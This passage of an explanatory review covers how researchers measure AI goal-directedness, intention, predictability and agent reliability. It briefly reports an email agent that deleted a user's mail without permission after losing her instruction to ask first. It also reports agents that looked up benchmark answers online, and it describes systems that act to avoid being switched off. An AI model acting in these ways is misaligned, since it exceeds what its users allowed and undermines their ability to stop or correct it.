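| Moves at random | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

Never getting the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as always getting it, which explains the strange-looking last result. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to a mouse that does worse than chance, but they kept the unsigned version for simplicity.

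They also proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it has no influence over. If a keeper decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, whichever way it runs, the mouse scores zero for getting the cheese. This is sensible for a mouse, but less so for a football supporter who wears lucky socks to every match to help the team win. The supporter also scores zero for that goal, because the socks don't affect the result and the measure ignores what the agent believes about causes.

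When a system's goal is unknown, an analyst can search for the goal that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and the version for a known goal on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without being blown off a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the agent's score for reaching it fell, even though the agent still behaved optimally. More ways of behaving would have reached the larger area, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score from the search stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the target, which looked like a narrower goal. The score is therefore better understood as the strength of the evidence for a goal than as how much the system "wants" it.

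### The best and worst an agent could have done

Cano Córdoba and colleagues devised a test for use after an accident. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and investigators want to know whether its behaviour was aimed at a collision. They build a model that includes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian and the state of the road. For each moment before the crash, they compute three probabilities of a collision. P_max is the probability if the car drives to make a collision as likely as possible, P_min if it drives to make one as unlikely as possible, and P_agent if it follows its own program.

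scope = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If P_max is 0.9, P_min is 0.1 and P_agent is 0.7, the scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The car could have made a large difference to the risk, and its driving was three quarters of the way from the safest to the most dangerous. If the three figures were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.115, the quotient would again be 0.75, but the scope would be only 0.02. The car could hardly have changed the risk, so its quotient would be almost no evidence of its aims.

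Investigators average the quotients over the moments before the crash, weighting each by its scope, so the last instant, when the brakes can no longer help, counts for very little. They conclude that there is evidence of intention if the average is above an upper threshold, and evidence against it if the average is below a lower one. If the average falls between the two, or if the average scope is too small, they try variations, such as a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible earlier.

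The assessment of intent also depends on which alternatives the driving is compared with. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonably slow driving, since a car that never moves would hit nobody. Including it would lower P_min and make ordinary drivers look more as if they were trying to hit people.

A more basic problem is that an agent can make an outcome very likely without aiming at it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, which is parked next to it. He has made the car's destruction as likely as he could, so his quotient for destroying it is 1, even though that wasn't his aim. The variations would help here if they included one in which the garage was uninsured, since Bob would then not start the fire.

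### Intended effects and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob sets fire to a garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the money had been guaranteed, he would not have started the fire, so he intended to get the money. If only the destruction of the car had been guaranteed, he would still have started it, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

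Ward and colleagues built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed, roughly, that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. This definition fails when a person has two reasons to act and either would be enough. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 units to him, and he would lose 200 by going to jail. If planting the bomb gives him a 10% chance of going to jail, his expected loss is 20.

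Planting the bomb is then worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80 to Louis. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The same is true of Sibella, so the simple rule would imply that he intended neither death. But if both were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, and he would not plant the bomb. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were guaranteed. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both. If he valued only Rufus's death, the set would contain only that death.

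Ward and colleagues fixed two problems with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's further definition, of intending to bring about a particular result. First, the definition could count results that the agent has no power over. In their example, an app that recommends videos and scores points for viewing time does best when its user falls asleep with it running. Under the older definition, the app would intend this, although it cannot send anyone to sleep. Under the new one, an agent intends only what it believes it can influence. Second, the older definition could miss the real reason for an action if some other result would have been even better.

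The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. It could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed, so it intends each result, including staying switched on.

All this requires knowing what the agent believes and values. For systems that can't be inspected, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, in which the tester fixes an outcome in advance and watches whether the agent behaves differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes in its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No real system meets these conditions exactly, but they argue that capable ones may come close enough.

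Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it reached the coin reliably. When they instead put a coin directly in front of it, the agent ran past to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not been going to the far right to get the coin, because having the coin within reach did not change its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in various places, did change course, and they conclude that it intended to get the coins.

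They also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by instructing it to get the user to say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana straight away, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple. By the behavioural definition, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

Another test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated a French text that gave instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was "guaranteed", the definition implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to the text's subject by naming the explosive in English. It is hard to tell a language model that an outcome is already guaranteed without also giving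 it other information.

### Grading intentionality for accountability

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want a grade that regulators and companies could use to decide how closely to supervise a system. They use "functional intentionality" to mean behaviour of the kind from which lawyers and philosophers infer intent in people, and they leave aside whether the system is conscious. Their test rates a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

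- purpose, or whether its behaviour is organised around a stable objective;
- foresight, or whether it anticipates the consequences of what it does;
- volition, or whether it starts things without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, or whether it keeps going over time and through interruptions; and
- coherence, or whether its steps and explanations fit together.

The overall score is the plain average, which they convert to a level. An average below 1 gives level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at averages of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. They estimate that a system which drafts and revises commercial contracts with little oversight would score about 3.0 and reach level 3. They suggest that a lawyer should have to approve important clauses at that level. They consider intentionality something developers can adjust. For example, giving a system less memory between sessions would reduce its temporal commitment.

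Chiappetta and Mahari's paper is a proposal, and they have yet to show that different raters would give a system the same score. The average can also hide important differences between systems. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2. This puts it at the same level as a system that scores 3 on everything, although the first sounds much more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending restrictions for particular combinations of scores, such as limits on long unsupervised runs for a system that is persistent but has little foresight.

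### A thermostat, a chess program and an email agent

The definitions give different answers for simple and complicated machines, partly because some look for a goal and others look for something more.

| System | Goal | Plan | Intention in Bratman's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature on its dial | None | None |
| Chess program | To win | The best line of moves it has found | None that outlasts the current move |
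| Belief-desire-intention robot | Stored in the program | Stored, with gaps to fill in later | Stored, and protected by a filter |
| Language-model agent | Usually what its user typed | Text in its context window, if it writes one | Depends on whether the model keeps acting on that text |

A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm scores 0.69 for keeping the room at the right temperature, the same as the perfect mouse. It also passes the behavioural test of intention, because it leaves the heating off if a fire warms the room. A higher gas bill is only a side effect, since paying the bill in advance would not change what the thermostat does.

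A lit match near a thermostat's sensor will make the thermostat turn off the heating in a freezing room. Strictly speaking, then, its behaviour depends on the sensor's reading. In normal use the reading and the room's temperature go together, so the thermostat's goal-directedness score is the same for both, and only an intervention such as the match can separate them.

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has very simple beliefs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning and learning, rather than as a yes-or-no property. They rank a motion-sensitive light switch near the bottom, and a thermostat would rank close to it. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has more of these capacities, and they see little reason to deny that it is a limited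 agent.

A chess program has a much clearer goal. Very few ways of playing win regularly against a strong opponent, so a program that does win provides strong evidence that it is playing to win. Many ways of playing would beat a beginner, so winning then is weaker evidence. The score can grow large because it adds up over decisions. With about 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns, the maximum is 40 × log 30, or about 136. This is about 200 times the maximum for a thermostat making one decision, but the program isn't 200 times as goal-directed, because the higher score reflects more opportunities to show what it is aiming at.

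The counterfactual definition also works well for chess. Suppose a program takes a rook in a way that leaves it with weak pawns. If some other move had also won the rook, that move would have been at least as good, so the program intended to win the rook. The weak pawns are a side effect, because guaranteeing them would not have made any other move more attractive.

Yet a typical chess program has no intentions in Bratman's sense. It may have spent ten moves preparing an attack on the king, but at each turn it searches again and will drop the attack for any move it rates even slightly higher. It can do this because deliberating again takes only a few seconds. Cariani, citing earlier work, notes that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation is simple enough. So a machine can have a definite goal and detailed plans, and pursue the goal very effectively, without being committed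 to any of the plans.

A language-model agent's measured goal-directedness depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst examines. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system whose behaviour involves no randomness counts as fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. The state of a mailbox is a better outcome to examine. The analyst could give copies of Yue's agent a series of mailboxes and test how well the aim of removing old mail predicts what the copies do.

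They could also include a mailbox whose old mail was already gone. If the agent stopped at once, then by the behavioural definition it had been deleting messages to get rid of old mail. Changing the mailbox itself would be safer than telling the agent that the old mail was gone, as the explosives test suggests. The same method would work for approval. An agent that normally asks first, but skips the question when its owner has already said yes, intends to get approval.

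Yue's agent might not keep that intention. In the robot with a belief-desire-intention design, the filter removes incompatible options before the robot considers them. The instruction to ask first was a sentence in the model's input. It made some actions more likely and others less likely while it was there, but it couldn't remove any options. The same is true of the rule in the agent's memory file.

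Chiappetta and Mahari cite Clawdbot, later renamed OpenClaw, as an example of a system with increasingly intentional behaviour. Yue's agent would probably get a high rating for temporal commitment because it kept clearing the inbox, but a single rating can't show that it didn't stick to asking first.

### Whether a fitted goal is a real one

A goal can fit a system's behaviour without existing inside the system. An engineer could build a toy mouse with only two instructions, to go left if the cheese is on the left and right if it is on the right. The toy would score 0.69. Nothing in it represents cheese as something to obtain, so one could reasonably say that the goal exists only in the analyst's model.

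It is also too easy to attribute goals, because one can always say that a system's goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by letting the analyst exclude the system's own actions from the possible targets, so that the goal has to concern something in the world. Another option is to penalise complicated goals. Either rule excludes the most trivial cases, but the toy mouse satisfies both.

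On Dennett's view, if treating the toy as a cheese-seeker reliably predicts its behaviour, there is no further fact about whether it really seeks cheese. But a prediction can be reliable in some conditions and fail in others. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was at the end, so "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, only "it wants to reach the end" still predicted the agent's behaviour well.

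This suggests a stricter standard, under which a goal is real to the extent that it still predicts behaviour when someone changes the circumstances. The toy mouse would probably fail if someone put the cheese behind a barrier, because it has no instruction for going round. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score covers only the conditions in which the analyst observes the system, and suggest that interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones. But nobody can try every intervention, so a goal that has predicted behaviour through many changes may still fail to predict it after another.

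Researchers could instead try to identify a network's goals from the computations it performs, which might give results that hold up in new conditions. In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues thought this kind of research was too young to rely on and that behavioural tests were more practical for the time being. Internal evidence can also mislead, even in programs that people can read, because a programmer can label a piece of data "goal" without any other part of the program using it. To show that something inside a system is its goal, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

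The two approaches therefore depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues planned to combine them by defining goals over a network's internal states and measuring how well those goals predict what the network does.

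## Predictability and what autonomy does to it

Knowing a system's goal is useful largely because it helps people predict what the system will do. The first premise of the argument linking autonomy to irresponsibility is that prediction gets harder as autonomy increases. Whether that is true depends on who is predicting, what they are trying to predict, and how far ahead.

Yue's email agent illustrates all three. Before she connected it to her real inbox, anyone could have predicted that it would search her mail, but not how it would word each search. When the agent lost her instruction to wait, Yue was surprised, but some of her readers were not. Once the agent had written "Nuclear option" in its notes, its next few commands were much easier to guess than they would have been that morning.

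An observer may want to predict a single action, the outcome of a whole task, whether the agent will stay within its limits, or when it will fail. Some may be easy to predict when others are not. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for wording it could not have predicted, but wants to be sure the speech will contain nothing offensive. The example comes from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues that anticipating everything a system does is often neither practical nor desirable, and that people should instead try to predict how good or safe the result will be.

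### A definition with the observer in it

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the error that remains after the best available forecaster has done its work:

unpredictability = min over forecasters in F of E[S(forecast, result)]

F is the set of forecasters that someone can build or consult with limited data, time and computing power. S is a score that penalises bad forecasts, and E is the average over the situations in which people use the system. The forecaster knows the history up to the present and forecasts a result some chosen time ahead.

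Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads on every toss. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no forecaster can do better on average without information about the individual toss.

Often, though, a better forecaster would help. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car does worse as the road gets more winding, another does worse in fog, two are affected by both, and the last two show no obvious pattern. An observer who looks only at the map can predict the first car's failures well. The observer also needs a weather report to predict the failures of the car that does worse in fog and the two affected by both. The weather report makes those three cars more predictable to that observer without changing the cars themselves.

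The forecaster may be a person, the system itself, or a separate program. In one study described in the paper, researchers trained a small model to forecast whether versions of GPT-3 would succeed at reformatting data. By skipping tasks that the small model gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. People have been less successful. Their ratings of a question's difficulty predict language models' performance fairly well, but they make poor use of this when trying to spot wrong answers.

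### What a looser instruction changes

A customer who tells an agent "Book this flight" leaves it one option. If she says "Book any trip under $1,000", 64 itineraries may qualify. If all 64 seem equally likely to her, her uncertainty about the agent's choice is log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

She is much less uncertain about whether the agent will keep to the price limit. Even if it goes over budget in one booking out of a hundred, her uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits. Loosening her instruction has made the itinerary much harder to predict, but it has hardly affected how well she can predict whether the agent will stay within the limit.

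Her 6 bits of uncertainty also depend on what she knows and when she is asked. If she has learned that the agent books only direct flights, and eight of the itineraries are direct, her uncertainty falls to 3 bits. If she knows that it always takes the cheapest trip and she can see the prices, she has no uncertainty. If she watches it open the page of an airline that offers four of the trips, her uncertainty falls to 2 bits just before it books.

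Six bits is also the most uncertainty she could have about a choice among 64 options. If she knows that the agent picks the same itinerary nine times out of ten and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining 63, her uncertainty is only about 1.1 bits. Giving an agent more options raises the maximum uncertainty about its choice, but the actual uncertainty depends on how it chooses. The maximum applies only if the agent keeps to its permissions. Yue's agent had no permission to delete anything, so a calculation based on its permissions would have missed the deletions.

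### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Consistency is how similarly a system behaves when it repeats a task, and accuracy is how often it succeeds. Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each attempts the same 100 tasks many times. The steady agent always completes the same 80 and fails the other 20, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

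Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, measure the consistency of outcomes with a simple formula, where p is the success rate on a task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

For the steady agent, p is either 1 or 0, and both values give 1, so its consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, every task gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

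An observer who knows which 20 tasks the steady agent fails can predict its results perfectly. For the erratic agent, the best forecast is an 80% chance of success every time, and the average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. But a newcomer who knows only that both agents succeed 80% of the time will have an error of 0.16 with either of them. The steady agent's consistency makes it predictable to the newcomer only once they have learned which tasks it fails.

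Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from chance aleatory. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) uses a similar distinction to study how predictable AI systems feel to their users. One participant expected a system to become "more and more predictable" with experience. With the steady agent they would be right, and with the erratic one they would soon stop improving. (Another participant wondered what would be the point of a system that was too predictable.)

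A system's failures can be hard to predict even when its behaviour is perfectly consistent. If a program labels every photograph "cat", anyone can predict its next label. But predicting when the label will be wrong requires working out which photographs don't show cats, which is the task the program was meant to do. A predictable system also isn't necessarily useful, since a system that fails every time is completely predictable.

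### Whether agents know when they have failed

An agent would be much safer to leave unsupervised if it could tell its user which results to distrust. Rabanser and colleagues test whether agents can do this by asking each one, after it finishes a task, to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They score the ratings in three ways.

Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. To score this, Rabanser and colleagues sort the confidence ratings into groups, compare the average confidence with the success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1.

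Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded. The discrimination score, known as AUROC, is the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a perfect score is 1.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The Princeton version subtracts this from 1, so a higher score is better.

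Here is how three ways of reporting confidence would score for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, if ties count as half in the discrimination score:

| Confidence the agent reports | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Always 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 95% after a success, 30% after a failure | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which bookings to check. The third is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful, because the user can limit checks to the bookings with low ratings.

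All of these ratings come after the work is done. An agent that reports low confidence in a flight it has just booked may still spare its user a wasted trip to the airport, but a warning before it paid would have been better.

### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 airline tasks after excluding 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

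The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* as of late November 2026, and higher values are better in every range.

| Dimension | Metric | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run | 0.55 to 0.87 |
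| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness | When tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| | When data formats change | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| | When someone rewords the task | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| | Brier score | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 to 0.99 |
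| | Mildness of violations | 0.39 to 0.88 |

The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Most handled broken tools well but were more easily disrupted by reworded requests, even though users reword requests all the time. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. The leaderboard's most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time and scores 0.80 for calibration, 0.54 for discrimination and 0.81 on the Brier measure. An agent with the same success rate that always reported complete certainty would have scored almost the same. For 12 of the 15 agents, always forecasting the agent's overall success rate would have produced a better Brier score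 than the agent's own confidence ratings did.

The study's main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 on the leaderboard, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The two are a little awkward to compare because an agent can raise its reliability score by failing the same way every time. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

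Outcome consistency also isn't fully independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time overall cannot score below 0.81, however randomly its failures occur. With only five runs per task, the formula also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0 but would average 0.2, because the results of five runs are often lopsided. An earlier version of the study understated consistency because an error in the formula gave a score of zero to any task whose result varied at all. The team corrected the error after readers pointed it out.

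Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, sometimes from websites that hosted copies, and they blocked the routes they found. They tried only one harness per benchmark. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the other models that METR found could finish a week's work.

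In *New Paper*, an article about the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Whether freedom makes agents less predictable

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent's freedom to choose its own means, which it calls solution autonomy, can make its actions "unexpected and unpredictable". The flight example supports this claim about actions, at least for the maximum uncertainty. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites research finding that tighter control in organisations made people's behaviour more uniform, and suggests that more autonomous agents will be better able to "deviate from intended norms". That would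 affect whether agents stay within their limits, as well as which steps they take. This suggestion is a conjecture, because the research studied employees and not AI.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested agents by running them repeatedly on identical tasks. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87 out of 1. They were less consistent in the details they gave the tools (in a flight search, these might be the dates), scoring 0.69. When the task description was ambiguous, the consistency of these details was 28% lower than with structured tasks. The choice of model made less difference, and its effect on these details was not statistically significant.

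This supports the first premise, but ambiguity and freedom aren't the same thing. "Book any trip under $1,000" is clear and leaves the agent free to choose, whereas "Sort out my travel" makes it guess what its user wants. Some of the variation Yagubyan measured may have come from such guesses. If so, a clearer request could reduce the variation without taking away any of the agent's options.

The Princeton results suggest the same thing. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, where they had a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where they could browse the web freely. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks also differ in other ways, including difficulty. None of these experiments varied how often an agent had to ask for approval, which would have been a more direct test.

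Variation in an agent's steps can be harmless if the agent still reaches the same answer. Mehta (2026) tested this in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Four models each answered 200 questions that required them to look things up, ten times per question. On average, ten runs of the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two different sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. The gap remained after Mehta accounted for the difficulty of the questions.

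An agent's steps and its outcome aren't independent, and an agent that keeps changing its approach is more likely to be wrong. Observers therefore can't ignore the steps entirely, but they can predict failure by running the task several times and checking whether the runs agree, without asking the agent how confident it is. In Mehta's tests, measures of this kind had AUROC scores of 0.62 to 0.78.

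Runs tend to diverge early. Yagubyan traced 60% of the divergence to the first two steps, and for one model Mehta tested, runs first diverged at step two on about half of the questions. Someone who has seen an agent's first steps can therefore probably predict the rest of the run much better than someone forecasting it beforehand.

Abichandani and Chong (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, use this idea in a measure that estimates how much two separate runs starting from any given point in a task would contradict each other. In their tests on Qwen models, using the measure reduced variation between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and agents made more progress on their tasks in all eight.

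### Random and systematic failures

An agent also becomes more autonomous when it works for longer without anyone stepping in. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models that work for longer fail more randomly. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The variance share, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. A share of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes, and a share of 1 means its mistakes are all random.

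For a task that an agent either passes or fails, the arithmetic is simple. If success counts as 1 and the success rate is p, bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and they add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. For the steady and erratic agents, averaged over all their tasks, this gives:

| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
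| Erratic | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The erratic agent's variance of 0.16 equals the error the best forecaster could not avoid. For tasks of this kind, variance measures how unpredictable the outcome is to someone who knows the agent's success rate on each task.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included taking multiple-choice exams, answering questions about AI safety, and fixing software bugs, where unit tests could check the fixes. On all of these tasks, the variance share was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

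Models spend longer on harder questions, so this could have been an effect of difficulty. The researchers therefore also compared longer-than-median runs of the same question with shorter ones. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share, although accuracy was similar in both groups. This comparison is the best evidence for the first premise, because a group with the same total error but a higher variance share must have more variance, and so be less predictable.

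*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so long runs might scatter more because of the questions rather than the models. If so, a forecaster could still expect long runs to be more erratic, but cutting an agent's runs short might not make it more predictable.

There is some reason to doubt that cutting runs short would help. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. A run that goes long on its own may be a sign that the model is struggling, while extra time granted in advance may let the model find its mistakes.

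### Larger models and repeated attempts

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. The share of the remaining errors due to variance fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these models reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

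RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that in most of the experiments the variance share stayed level or fell as models grew, and argued that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with almost no errors can have a very high variance share, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has a share of 0.

Under the pass-or-fail formula, the variance share on a single task is p, the success rate. If the erratic agent improves from 80% to 99% on every task, its share rises from 0.8 to 0.99, but its variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.01. The agent becomes much easier to predict while appearing more "incoherent". So even if larger models have a higher variance share on hard questions, they aren't necessarily less predictable.

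A member of the research team agreed with some of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The Princeton study, using a different measure, similarly found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task.

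Repeated attempts can reduce random failures. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question on a science exam and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. Averaging the erratic agent's results in groups of four would reduce its variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and its variance share from 0.8 to 0.5. If its right answers all matched and it went with the majority of five attempts, it would be right about 94% of the time. The steady agent would gain nothing, since it would make the same mistake five times.

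An agent booking a trip could draft five plans and compare them before paying for anything, even though it can't book five trips and take the average. Mehta tested a similar method, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. Accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points over single runs, to 87% or 88%, but the agents answered only 54% to 62% of the questions and left the rest for someone else.

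No independent team seems to have repeated the bias-variance experiments, which used models from 2025. The Princeton study offers a partial check on newer models. As GAIA tasks got harder, outcome consistency fell for some models and rose for others, so it is premature to say that harder tasks always make agents more erratic. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

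The method also works only for tasks with a right answer to measure bias against, such as exam questions or code checked by unit tests, and not for requests such as planning a holiday. This matters for Hägele and colleagues' broader conclusion that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM thinks the experiments can't support such a forecast about far more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues make an exception for models whose training rewarded the wrong goal, where they expect bias to dominate as the models improve. Such a model would fail in much the same way each time, so someone who knew what goal it had learned might be able to predict its failures.

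## Predicting a system from its goals and plans

The usual example of a system that people can predict from its goal is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted what it would play on move 20, but they could predict that it would try to win, because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves. If the example generalises, an agent can have great freedom in choosing its steps and still be predictable in the way its user cares about.

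### Vinge's principle

The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge would have had to be as clever as his character to work out what the character would do.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when the task is too complicated for perfect play. If Kasparov could have predicted every move Deep Blue would make, he could have played at least as well by making those moves himself.

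As a chess program improves, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind and contrasts it with uncertainty about a random player. In its example, a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect very different results.

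To see why, suppose that ten times in a game she sees two sensible moves, one winning and one losing, and can't tell which is which. She gives each a 50% chance of being played. Deep Blue can tell them apart and picks the winning move all ten times. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, so its chance of picking all ten winning moves is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Her forecasts of single moves are equally well calibrated for both players. But she also knows that Deep Blue's choices will turn out to be good ones, which she can't express as a forecast of any one move.

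She should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which system plays it. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage she missed, and she should raise her estimate of Deep Blue's chances of winning. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The principle does not hold in some domains, such as noughts and crosses, where anyone who has learned the perfect strategy can play as well as any machine. One of Arbital's readers objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true, but the calculation would take far too long, so the principle must be about people who predict without a machine's help and in a reasonable time.

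An observer may be able to predict some things about a system without knowing its goal. In Arbital's example, an engineer looking at an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for, because efficient power is useful for almost any purpose. Some behavior that can be predicted this way is unwelcome, such as trying to stay switched on, which is also useful for almost any purpose.

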